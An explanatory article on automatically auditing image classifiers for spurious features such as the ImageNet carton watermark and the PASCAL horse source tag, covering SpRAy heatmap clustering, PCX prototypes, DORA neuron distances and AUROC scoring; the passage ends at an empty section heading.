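# Auditing vision models automatically for spurious behaviour with outlier detection and concept alignment

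## Spurious correlations and what an audit looks for

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. The network can learn to use any feature that helps it match the labels, whether or not that feature has anything to do with the object. A *spurious concept* is a visual feature that accompanies a class in the training images but is not a valid reason for predicting it. Auditing a classifier for spurious behaviour means finding out whether it relies on such features. Automated methods try to do this without a person looking through every image.

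A well-documented case is the "carton" (cardboard box) class in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, point out that many of the class's training pictures have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. Often there is also a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom-right corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, had already found marks in both places by grouping explanations of individual predictions.

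To find out how much the central watermark matters, Li and colleagues laid a similar one over every picture in ImageNet's validation set, which is kept back from training. The watermark reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. On cartons alone, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points from 48%. The added characters spell the Chinese word for "shortcut" and don't name a factory, so the presence of the lettering seems to matter more than its wording.

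Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out pictures like these. ImageNet's validation cartons happen to have no watermark, so accuracy on them is only 48%, which at least hints at a problem. Suppose instead that every one of them had the watermark and that the other 999 classes stayed clean. The figures above imply that accuracy would be about 88% on cartons and unchanged on the other classes. Carton would look like a better-than-average class, and nothing in the score would show that the classifier has only a roughly even chance of recognising a plain box with no lettering. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the held-out set shares the correlation, and then cause systematic errors once the correlation breaks in use.

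An experiment in *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) shows how large those errors can be. The experimenters added a watermark to the training pictures, and the resulting classifier reached 52.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, against 78.9% for one trained without the watermark. A *planted artifact* like this is useful for testing audits because the experimenters know in advance what the audit should find.

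More training pictures from the same source would not help. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) restates a theoretical result that two causal accounts can fit the same training data and still differ on which feature is stable, meaning that it will keep predicting the label elsewhere. If the box and lettering always appear together, the pictures can't show which of them "carton" means. Someone has to add outside information, whether through pictures that show one without the other, edits that remove one of them, or knowledge of what a carton is.

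Researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin who became famous in the early 1900s for doing sums. In 1907 it came out that he was picking up cues from his questioners' body language. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gave the name to classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, for any reliance on spurious correlations. "Shortcut learning" means much the same. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists many examples, including medical imaging models that pick up hospital identifiers and the properties of particular scanners.

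A Clever Hans feature differs from a backdoor, which an attacker inserts on purpose, typically by adding a trigger to pictures of other things and changing their labels. The trigger is then the only thing in the picture that indicates the new label. The carton watermark appears in pictures of real cartons, so the cartons also indicate the label. Anders and colleagues argue that such features therefore influence the model less, and are harder to detect.

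### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, with one number each for red, green and blue, there are 150,528 of them. The network passes these through a series of layers made up of *neurons*, and a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in many designs replaces a negative total by zero:

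$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{jk}\,a_j + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection, and $b_k$ is the constant. The result $a_k$ is the *activation* of neuron $k$, a measure of how strongly it responds to the picture. Training sets the weights and constants. Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a map of activations called a *channel*. Auditors usually reduce this map to its average or maximum. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

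*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as two parts, split at any chosen layer. The first part turns the picture into a list of activations, and the second turns that list into class scores. Most audits of a model's insides work on this list, which may hold a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

Activation alone does not settle whether a neuron had any part in the answer. A neuron that responds to lettering may be highly active on a watermarked goldfish and still contribute nothing to the score for "goldfish". For that one needs its *relevance*: how much it contributed to one particular prediction. A common way to estimate relevance is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the class score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, each neuron dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.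 In the simplest version, neuron $j$ receives from neuron $k$ the amount

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 has two inputs, which contributed 6 and 2 to its sum. The neuron's relevance is split in proportion to these contributions, so the inputs receive 3 and 1. Because all the relevance is passed down, every layer has the same total, and the relevances at the input layer form a heatmap over the pixels. Practical versions adjust the formula from layer to layer to make it more stable.

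In this literature, a *concept* is a visual feature that a person could recognise and name, such as long fur, a wheel or a watermark. To identify a neuron's concept, auditors collect its *concept examples*, the pictures or patches that activate it most strongly. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used relevance to crop each picture to the part that matters, and found that 30 examples per neuron were enough for stable results on ImageNet.

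Several neurons may respond to the same concept, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. Many methods therefore look for a *concept direction* instead, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer that represents one concept. The sum of a picture's activations, each multiplied by its weight, should be high when the concept is present. Neurons, channels and directions are all *components*, parts of a network that can be studied separately.

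A person or a program still has to identify what the examples show. The usual tool for doing this automatically is an *image-text model* such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a palm tree should be close to the words "palm tree". Dreyer and colleagues average the vectors of a neuron's concept examples and compare the result with the vectors of phrases. A search for "watermark" then retrieves, from a model's thousands of neurons, those whose examples look most like watermarks.

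### Unusual, or unacceptable?

An auditor can use these tools to ask what in a model is unusual and, separately, what in it does not match the concepts a person would accept as reasons for the class.

Outlier detection does not require a list of possible spurious features in advance. The auditor compares predictions, or components, with one another and picks out the *outliers*, those far from the rest under some distance measure. For example, if a classifier recognises most cartons by their edges and flaps but some by the lettering in the middle, the heatmaps for the lettering group should be outliers.

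To look for a mismatch, someone must first write down the expected concepts. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body as valid, and palm trees and watermarks among the spurious concepts. If a component matches neither list, they call its concept unexpected and recommend a closer look. When they first labelled the components that a ResNet-50 used for "ox", several matched none of the available phrases, and manual inspection showed that these responded to watermarks, palm trees and Indian people. Many of the training pictures show farmers ploughing with oxen.

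An answer to either question is not proof. Unusual things are often just rare. For example, Anders and colleagues sorted ImageNet's "swimming trunks" pictures into 32 clusters according to how a classifier used them, and the cluster that stood out most contained good pictures of swimming trunks. A suspicious cluster, full of bare male torsos, ranked third.

A model may encode a mismatched concept without using it for the class in question, and a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the model will learn it. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues gave a distinctive colour to a fifth of the training examples of one handwritten digit and trained a network, repeating this for each digit in turn. For the 2 and the 4, the network barely used the colour to recognise the digit. An auditor who reported colour as a problem in those cases, because colour is irrelevant to which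 digit is shown, would have been wrong about the model.

### The stages of an audit

Either way, a suspicion needs following up, and audits tend to go through the same stages. The auditor runs a set of pictures through the model and collects activations or relevances. A statistical rule or a comparison with the list of expected concepts then produces *flags*, which are reports that a prediction, component or concept may be spurious. Each flag needs a descriptive name, since "neuron 800 in layer 3" is of little use. A person chooses the name after looking at the concept examples, or an image-text model proposes one.

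The auditor then tests whether the concept affects the output. This is easily done for the carton watermark by adding the lettering to pictures of other things and checking whether the score for "carton" goes up. Li and colleagues show a picture of a goldfish that is classified as a carton once the lettering is added. For other concepts, the auditor may have to generate new pictures or suppress the component inside the network.

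In the final stage, people who know the subject review the findings, because a concept is spurious only relative to a task. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" respond to Chinese watermarks, which is hard to justify. The classes most sensitive to Latin lettering included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable cue. Pahde and colleagues would ideally have developers and domain experts decide together which concepts are spurious. Their workflow, Reveal2Revise, then includes repairing the model and evaluating it again.

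Slice discovery, a related technique, starts from a classifier's mistakes. *Domino* (2022) defines it as searching a labelled dataset for coherent groups of pictures, or slices, on which a trained classifier does worse. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), for instance, clusters misclassified validation pictures. Slice discovery therefore depends on test pictures in which the correlation is broken, since a classifier that relies on a watermark to recognise cartons makes few errors on a test set full of watermarked cartons. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports a comparison in which most training triangles were orange and most training squares green. The Domino method missed the slices that would reveal this correlation, orange squares and green triangles, when the test pictures had the same make-up as the training set, but found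 them when the make-up was different.

### Scoring an audit

A *false alarm* is a flag on something legitimate, or on something that the model does not use. A *missed case* is a spurious concept that the model does use and the audit does not flag. Suppose an audit gives five neurons of a carton classifier the following suspicion scores, and that careful testing has already established the truth about each:

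| Neuron responds to | Suspicion score | Spurious and used for "carton"? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese watermark | 0.9 | yes |
| Palm leaves | 0.6 | no, the model ignores it |
| Web address in the corner | 0.4 | yes |
| Cardboard texture | 0.3 | no, it is valid |
| Folded flaps | 0.1 | no, it is valid |

If the audit flags everything above 0.5, it catches the watermark, misses the web address and wrongly flags the palm leaves. At a threshold of 0.35, it also catches the web address but still wrongly flags the palm leaves.

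Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that doesn't need one, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The example has two positives and three negatives, which make six pairs. The watermark ranks above all three negatives and the web address ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

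The same measure works for a single neuron. Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet pictures, made watermarked copies, and treated each neuron's activation as a detector of the watermark. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means the watermark reliably suppresses that neuron.

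## Finding unusual predictions

A classifier can give the same answer based on different image features, and its relevance heatmaps can show which ones it used. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used these heatmaps in an audit called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups, so that a person needs to check only a few examples from each.

### Clustering the heatmaps of a class

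The researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They used a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and adds up the evidence for each class. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

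The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted mostly the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these pictures came from the same horse-themed online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

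Editing the pictures confirmed the suspicion. Erasing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier classify it as a horse.

All this came from people looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical for a large dataset. SpRAy leaves most of the looking to a program. As Lapuschkin and colleagues describe it, the program computes a heatmap for every picture of the class and shrinks it to a 20-by-20 grid, adding up the relevance within each cell. (Grids with 5, 10 or 50 cells a side gave much the same results.) Next, it links each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the ones whose grids differ least from its own, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of pictures. The links go into a table $W$:

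$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } j, \text{ or } j \text{ among those of } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The "spectral" part of the name refers to what follows. Let $D$ be a diagonal table holding the number of links each heatmap has, and let $L = D - W$. This matrix, the graph Laplacian, has a useful property. For any list of values $v$, one per heatmap,

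$$v^\top L\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

Only linked pairs contribute to the sum. If a group of heatmaps has no links to the outside, setting $v$ to 1 for its members and 0 for everything else gives linked heatmaps equal values, so the sum is zero. This $v$ is an eigenvector of $L$ with eigenvalue 0, and $L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate groups.

Suppose three heatmaps concentrate on the horse and are all linked to one another, and two others concentrate on the tag and are linked to each other. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real heatmaps seldom divide so neatly. Adding a link between one horse heatmap and one tag heatmap changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Now there is only one zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second value. SpRAy uses this jump, called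 the *eigengap*, to estimate the number of groups. (The published experiments used a rescaled $L$ to make classes with different numbers of pictures comparable.) An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group using the eigenvectors, and a person inspects the result.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the eigenvalues showed clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the program found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In the remaining two, it lay on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group.

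When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the program grouped them by layout and colour, not by the tag, because a tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs look alike. Comparing the two classifiers' scores would not have helped either. Their scores differed most on birds, dogs and sheep, so an auditor who started with those classes would have missed the horses.

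The horse result is a rediscovery, because the researchers already knew about the tag. SpRAy's finding in the neural network's "aeroplane" class is better evidence for the method, because people had missed the problem when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. This network accepts only square pictures, so its developers had padded the shorter side by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually adds a band of plain blue. The eigenvalues for the class had large gaps, and one of the groups consisted of predictions that relied on the padding. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected the network's output.

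A group of similar heatmaps can still be harmless, and identifying what the group represents takes some care. In the horse pictures, hurdles also seemed to affect the neural network's performance, but its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider and left out the hurdle. Horses photographed in mid-jump have a distinctive pose, and a hurdle in the picture is a good sign of that pose.

### When the artifact moves

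SpRAy split the images with the source tag into two groups even though the classifier was using one cue, presumably because the tag ends up in a different part of the grid when portrait and landscape heatmaps are resized to the same shape. This points to a weakness in SpRAy, which compares heatmaps cell by cell. A watermark produces matching heatmaps only if it is always in the same part of the picture.

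Suppose two heatmaps each have all their relevance (say, 1 unit) in a single cell. If it is the same cell, the ordinary Euclidean distance between them is 0. If the cells are different, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, whether they are neighbours or at opposite corners of the grid. A tag that has shifted by one cell therefore counts as an entirely different cue. Coarser grids tolerate small shifts, but they also mix the tag with whatever is next to it.

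Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to address this problem and to handle ImageNet. Earlier applications had mostly involved datasets of a few hundred pictures, and still took much manual work. One change was to add a similarity based on the Wasserstein distance, which treats relevance as material and measures how much of it must be moved, and how far, to turn one heatmap into the other. In the example above, the distance is 1 for neighbouring cells and about 27 for opposite corners of a 20-by-20 grid. Heatmaps with slightly shifted tags therefore stay close together.

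The other way around the problem is to cluster relevances from a hidden layer instead of comparing pixels. Relevance propagation passes through every layer before it reaches the input, so an auditor can stop it at a hidden layer and use the relevances there. If one channel responds to lettering, its relevance summed over all positions is high wherever the lettering is in the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that hidden layers can also help when cues occupy the same pixels, such as a background texture and a colour cast over the whole picture. A pixel heatmap can't tell these cues apart, but they may well be in different channels.

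 ImageNet's 1,000 classes raise a more practical difficulty, which is where to look first. Anders and colleagues rank the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, using Fisher discriminant analysis. This technique looks for the direction along which two groups are furthest apart relative to their own spread. With group averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ along that direction and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, the score is

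$$J = \frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

Two groups that each have a variance of 1 score 8 if their averages are 1 and 5, but only 0.5 if their averages are 1 and 2. An auditor can start with the highest scores, although a high score only means that the model treats some pictures of a class very differently from others.

Spectral Signature, an older technique for finding backdoors, also looks for odd pictures within a class. It finds the direction in which the class's activations vary most, and scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Anders and colleagues explain that it usually detects the mislabelled picture rather than the trigger. Watermarked cartons are labelled correctly, so the technique has much less to detect.

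### Distance from the typical prediction

Clustering describes a collection of predictions, but someone who runs a classifier may also want to know whether its latest prediction is normal. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) propose Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) for this purpose. PCX also works in a hidden layer.

PCX treats each channel as a concept and adds up its relevance over all positions. It then divides the results by the sum of their absolute values, so that they read as percentages. Each prediction becomes a list of numbers, $\nu$, that gives the share of every concept. After doing this for all the training pictures of a class, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists:

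$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Each term is a bell-shaped cloud of predictions with centre $\mu_i$, weight $\lambda_i$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that sets its width and tilt. The centres are the *prototypes*, typical ways of recognising the class. For flamingos, one prototype represents birds in water. The auditor chooses how many prototypes to fit.

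For a new prediction, PCX computes the log-likelihood, $\log p(\nu)$. A low value means the model has used its concepts in an unusual way for this class. The difference from the nearest prototype, $\Delta = \nu - \mu_i$, then shows which concepts the model used more than normal (positive entries) and which it used less (negative entries).

Suppose a carton classifier has one prototype and three relevant concepts: flaps, cardboard texture and fur. Their average shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the shares vary independently. A new picture has shares of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.35.

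| Concept | Class mean | New prediction | Difference | Standard deviations from the mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cardboard texture | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −2 | 4 |
| Fur | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 | +5 | 25 |

The squared distances add up to 29.25. If the Gaussian describes the class fairly well, the sum averages 3 and exceeds 16.3 for only about one prediction in a thousand, so this prediction is a clear outlier. Its log-likelihood is −9.8, against 4.8 for a prediction exactly at the mean. Fur accounts for 25 of the 29.25, probably because there is an animal in the box. Its raw difference is only slightly larger than that of cardboard texture, but its share normally varies half as much.

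The covariance matrix accounts for correlations between concepts. If flaps and cardboard texture usually rise and fall together, a picture that is high on one and low on the other is unusual, even when neither value is unusual by itself. However, estimating the matrix takes a lot of data. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one of the networks in the study, has 512 channels, so its covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while ImageNet has at most 1,300 training pictures per class. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few pictures.

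One example is an ostrich behind a fence. VGG-16 classified it correctly, but the log-likelihood was low, and the difference vector showed that the fence had contributed far more than it normally does, so the prediction deserves a second look. Another outlier was a bald eagle hanging from the ceiling as an exhibit. The concepts for feathers were as relevant as usual, but those for the beak and the natural surroundings were missing. The image was unusual, but nothing was obviously wrong with the concepts the model used.

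#### How well does it detect outliers?

To measure this, the researchers used families of animals in ImageNet, such as terriers, snakes and cats. They fitted a mixture to the predictions for eight classes from one family, and then tested whether the log-likelihood could distinguish further pictures of those classes from pictures of five other classes in the same family. They repeated this seven times for each of seven families and averaged the results over the layers of the network. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

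| What the mixture describes | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, from layer-wise relevance propagation | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Average activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Maximum activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

The detector does little better than guessing when it uses activations. Using relevance instead helps a great deal, probably because relevance leaves out concepts that the model did not use for the class in question. The covariances help too. When the detector instead uses only the distance to the nearest centre of a simpler clustering, the AUROC for EfficientNet falls from 82.8% to 77.6%.

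Even so, for VGG-16 about three in ten pairs are in the wrong order. The test also doesn't closely match the purpose of an audit. It measures whether PCX can distinguish a Norfolk terrier from breeds it has seen, and a terrier with a watermark might be easier or harder to detect.

A second experiment tested whether PCX could detect pictures from entirely different datasets, such as textures and street scenes. The competing methods included Energy, a score that combines the model's outputs for all classes without using its hidden layers. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over four such datasets and three networks.

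| Method | Trained on CUB-200 (bird species) | Trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, log-likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance between activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX is clearly better on birds, and Energy is slightly better on the other two. Energy's poor average on birds is due in large part to one network, EfficientNet, for which it scored 47.7% on one of the foreign datasets. Without that network, PCX still leads by 98.5% to 95.7%. There is no strong reason to prefer PCX for rejecting foreign pictures alone, but Energy cannot list the concepts behind a decision.

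That list proved useful when PCX failed. It classed a blurred photograph from one of the foreign datasets as a normal "Windsor tie" because of the blur. ImageNet has many low-resolution pictures of ties, and VGG-16 had learned to treat blur as a sign of one, so the prototype PCX compared the photograph with was itself flawed.

### The watermark in the typical carton

The same thing happened with cartons. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted a single prototype to VGG-16's carton predictions, the prototype's most relevant concept was the Chinese watermark, so an auditor who inspected only the outliers would have missed it.

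A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training pictures in a class have a watermark, and that the watermark's relevance is $r$ in those pictures and 0 in the others. The mean is then $pr$ and the variance is $r^2 p(1-p)$. The squared standardised distance of a watermarked picture from the mean is

$$\frac{(r - pr)^2}{r^2 p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

and for a picture without the watermark it is $p/(1-p)$. The strength of the model's reliance, $r$, has cancelled out. All that matters is how common the watermark is:

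| Share of pictures with the watermark | Distance of a watermarked picture | Distance of a clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 4 |

Watermarked pictures are extreme outliers when they make up 2% of the pictures, but at 80% they are the norm and the boxes without a watermark look suspicious. Fitting more prototypes only partly solves this. The watermarked pictures may get their own prototype, but they are then close to it, so none of them is an outlier. Someone still has to examine the prototypes and recognise that the watermark is a problem. Outlier methods in general have this limitation.

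The outliers included a group of cats sitting in cartons. Cat features raised the model's score for "carton", and the model was confident about these pictures, so its output did not reveal the problem. With eight prototypes instead of one, the cats had their own prototype. The same happened with cats in buckets, white wolves behind fences and dogs with tennis balls.

Other prototypes exposed mistakes in the labels. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class includes tigers, and "passenger car", which should mean a railway carriage, includes buses. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, showed men in uniform with their heads outside the frame. Automatic cropping had cut the helmets out of training pictures, and the model had learned to predict the class from the uniforms.

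Interpreting a prototype also takes judgement. One channel that mattered for cartons responds to thin lines, such as those in a spider's web. The researchers think it probably responds both to printing on the side of a box and to the watermark laid over the photograph. It is reasonable to expect printing on a carton, so the channel's relevance alone does not show whether the model is doing anything wrong.

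A simpler check does not require the shortcut to be rare. For PASCAL VOC, where people had drawn a box around every object, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the classifier relies on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio for boats. Its heatmaps showed that it relied on water along the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

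This check works even when every picture of a class has the same fault, but someone has to draw the boxes. It also flags chairs, sofas and dining tables, because they tend to appear in the same photographs and the features of one lie outside the box of another. It would be of little use for cartons, because the watermark runs across the middle of the picture and much of it is likely to be inside the box.

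### Tests on harder shortcuts

SpRAy and PCX both start from a class score, but many current systems build on models that learned from pictures without class labels and so have no class score to explain. In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues adapted relevance methods to these models, for example by explaining why a model treats two pictures as similar. They found Clever Hans effects in widely used models of this kind and in models that detect anomalies in industrial products. Classifiers built on such models had the same problem and lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways.

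Delzer and Bender studied how well SpRAy itself works on shortcuts less convenient than a source tag. They wanted to repair classifiers trained on few pictures with strong spurious correlations. Most of the repair methods require information about which pictures contain the spurious feature, so they tested whether SpRAy could supply it.

*Auditing vision models automatically for spurious behaviour with outlier detection and concept alignment* uses five datasets, each with two classes. *Squares* consists of artificial pictures in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. Two more datasets contain photographs of celebrities' faces. In one, the task is to recognise smiles and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is. In the other, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The last two contain microscope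 images, one of tissue samples and one of ovarian follicles.

For all but the follicles, they selected 1,000 pictures in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the spurious feature and 98% of the other did not, which left 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature, and the other class had 10 exceptions among 500 pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version, ran SpRAy with different layers and settings, and compared the resulting groups with the true groups. The last column below gives the share of pictures SpRAy placed in each rare group that belonged there.

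| Dataset | Shortcut | Correct pictures in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 100% and 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% and 58.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable groups |
| Blond, both versions | Gender | No usable groups |
| Tissue, symmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 72.7% in one class, no usable groups in the other |
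| Tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 81.8% |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 76.1% and 63.4% |

Results were consistently good only for the artificial squares. In the symmetric smiling dataset, SpRAy's group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark contained six of the ten pictures that belonged there, along with 24 that did not.

The method may have missed the gender shortcut partly because the classifiers for blond hair did not use it much, since they still got about 40% of the worst-affected group right. That explanation does not work for the watermark, because the two classifiers for smiles depended on it heavily and were right only about 7.3% and 1.0% of the time in their worst groups.

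The result is surprising, because SpRAy had originally found a mark in the corner of the horse pictures. But the horse tag was either there or not, and about a fifth of the pictures had it. Here every face has a watermark, and its opacity varies continuously. The 10 exceptions may be too few and too varied to form a cluster. The task was also stricter than an audit, where the auditor needs to notice that a suspicious group exists and can tolerate some mistakes about which pictures are in it.

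Some of the failures might count as successes in an audit. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few pictures with a black bar across part of the image, all of which happened to be in one class. It often sorted the pictures of blond and dark-haired people by background colour. The researchers had set up different shortcuts, so their scoring did not count these findings. Both may have been real correlations in the small samples, but there were no labels to check them against.

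A more serious finding for an automatic audit is that four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups from SpRAy's output, though DBSCAN occasionally did. People made the groups in the table by plotting the output in two dimensions and drawing boundaries around the clusters by hand.

The choice of layer affected the results most. Background brightness was clearest in a layer about halfway through the network, while the other shortcuts usually showed up best near the end. The researchers had to try layers repeatedly and inspect each plot to find the right one. They couldn't rely on how readable the heatmaps were when choosing settings, because some clear heatmaps led to poor clusters and some messy ones led to good clusters. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

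## Finding unusual neurons

SpRAy and PCX can find a spurious feature only if it appears in some of the auditor's pictures. But a network that has learned to detect watermarks has neurons that do so even if none of those pictures contains a watermark. Some audits therefore compare a network's neurons with one another.

Inspecting neurons can also reveal problems that clustering predictions misses. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to show which side of the body it belongs to. Because the dataset shows all hands at about the same size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, which reveals the child's age. The concept examples of individual neurons showed that the networks relied on the letter, although SpRAy produced no cluster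 for it.

Inspecting neurons one at a time is slow, since a single layer may have 2,000 of them. *DORA* (Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis; Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) helps choose which to inspect first by measuring how similarly the neurons of a layer behave and flagging those least like the rest. It assumes that a watermark has little in common with the objects the network is supposed to recognise, so a neuron that detects watermarks should behave differently from neurons for fur, wheels or leaves.

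### Comparing two neurons

DORA compares two neurons using the *Extreme-Activation distance*, which uses only the pictures that activate each neuron most. The obvious alternative is to correlate the neurons' activations over many pictures.

In the version that uses real pictures, the program divides a dataset into blocks and takes the most activating picture from each, because a single picture from the whole dataset could be misleading. For example, the most activating picture for the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18 belongs to a different class, "dogsled", and shows several dogs.

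The program then runs neuron A's pictures through the network and records the average activation of A and of B. It does the same with B's pictures. This gives two vectors, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the distance depends on the angle between them:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_A, r_B)}$$

Here are two invented pairs of neurons:

| | Activations of A and B on A's pictures | Activations of A and B on B's pictures | Cosine | Distance |
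|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated neurons | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.71 |

The neurons in the first pair respond strongly to each other's pictures, as two neurons for similar dog breeds might. In the second pair, neither neuron responds to the other's pictures at all. The distance can exceed 0.71 when activations can be negative and each neuron's pictures suppress the other neuron.

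This is the *pairwise* version of the distance. The *layer-wise* version uses longer vectors, which contain the responses of every neuron in the layer to A's pictures and to B's. Suppose the layer has a third neuron, C, which detects snow. If A's pictures produce activations of (4, 0, 3) and B's produce (0, 4, 3), the cosine is 9/25 and the distance is 0.57. The pairwise distance would still be 0.71, because it leaves out C's response to the snow in both sets of pictures.

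DORA uses so few pictures that a person can look at them to find out why two neurons are close. The ResNet18 outputs for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close because both animals have stripes. The outputs for "broom" and "safe" are also close, and the pictures that strongly activate both have only a watermark in common. A surprisingly short distance can therefore expose a spurious concept too, although DORA's automatic search looks for neurons that are far from the others.

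### Real and synthetic pictures

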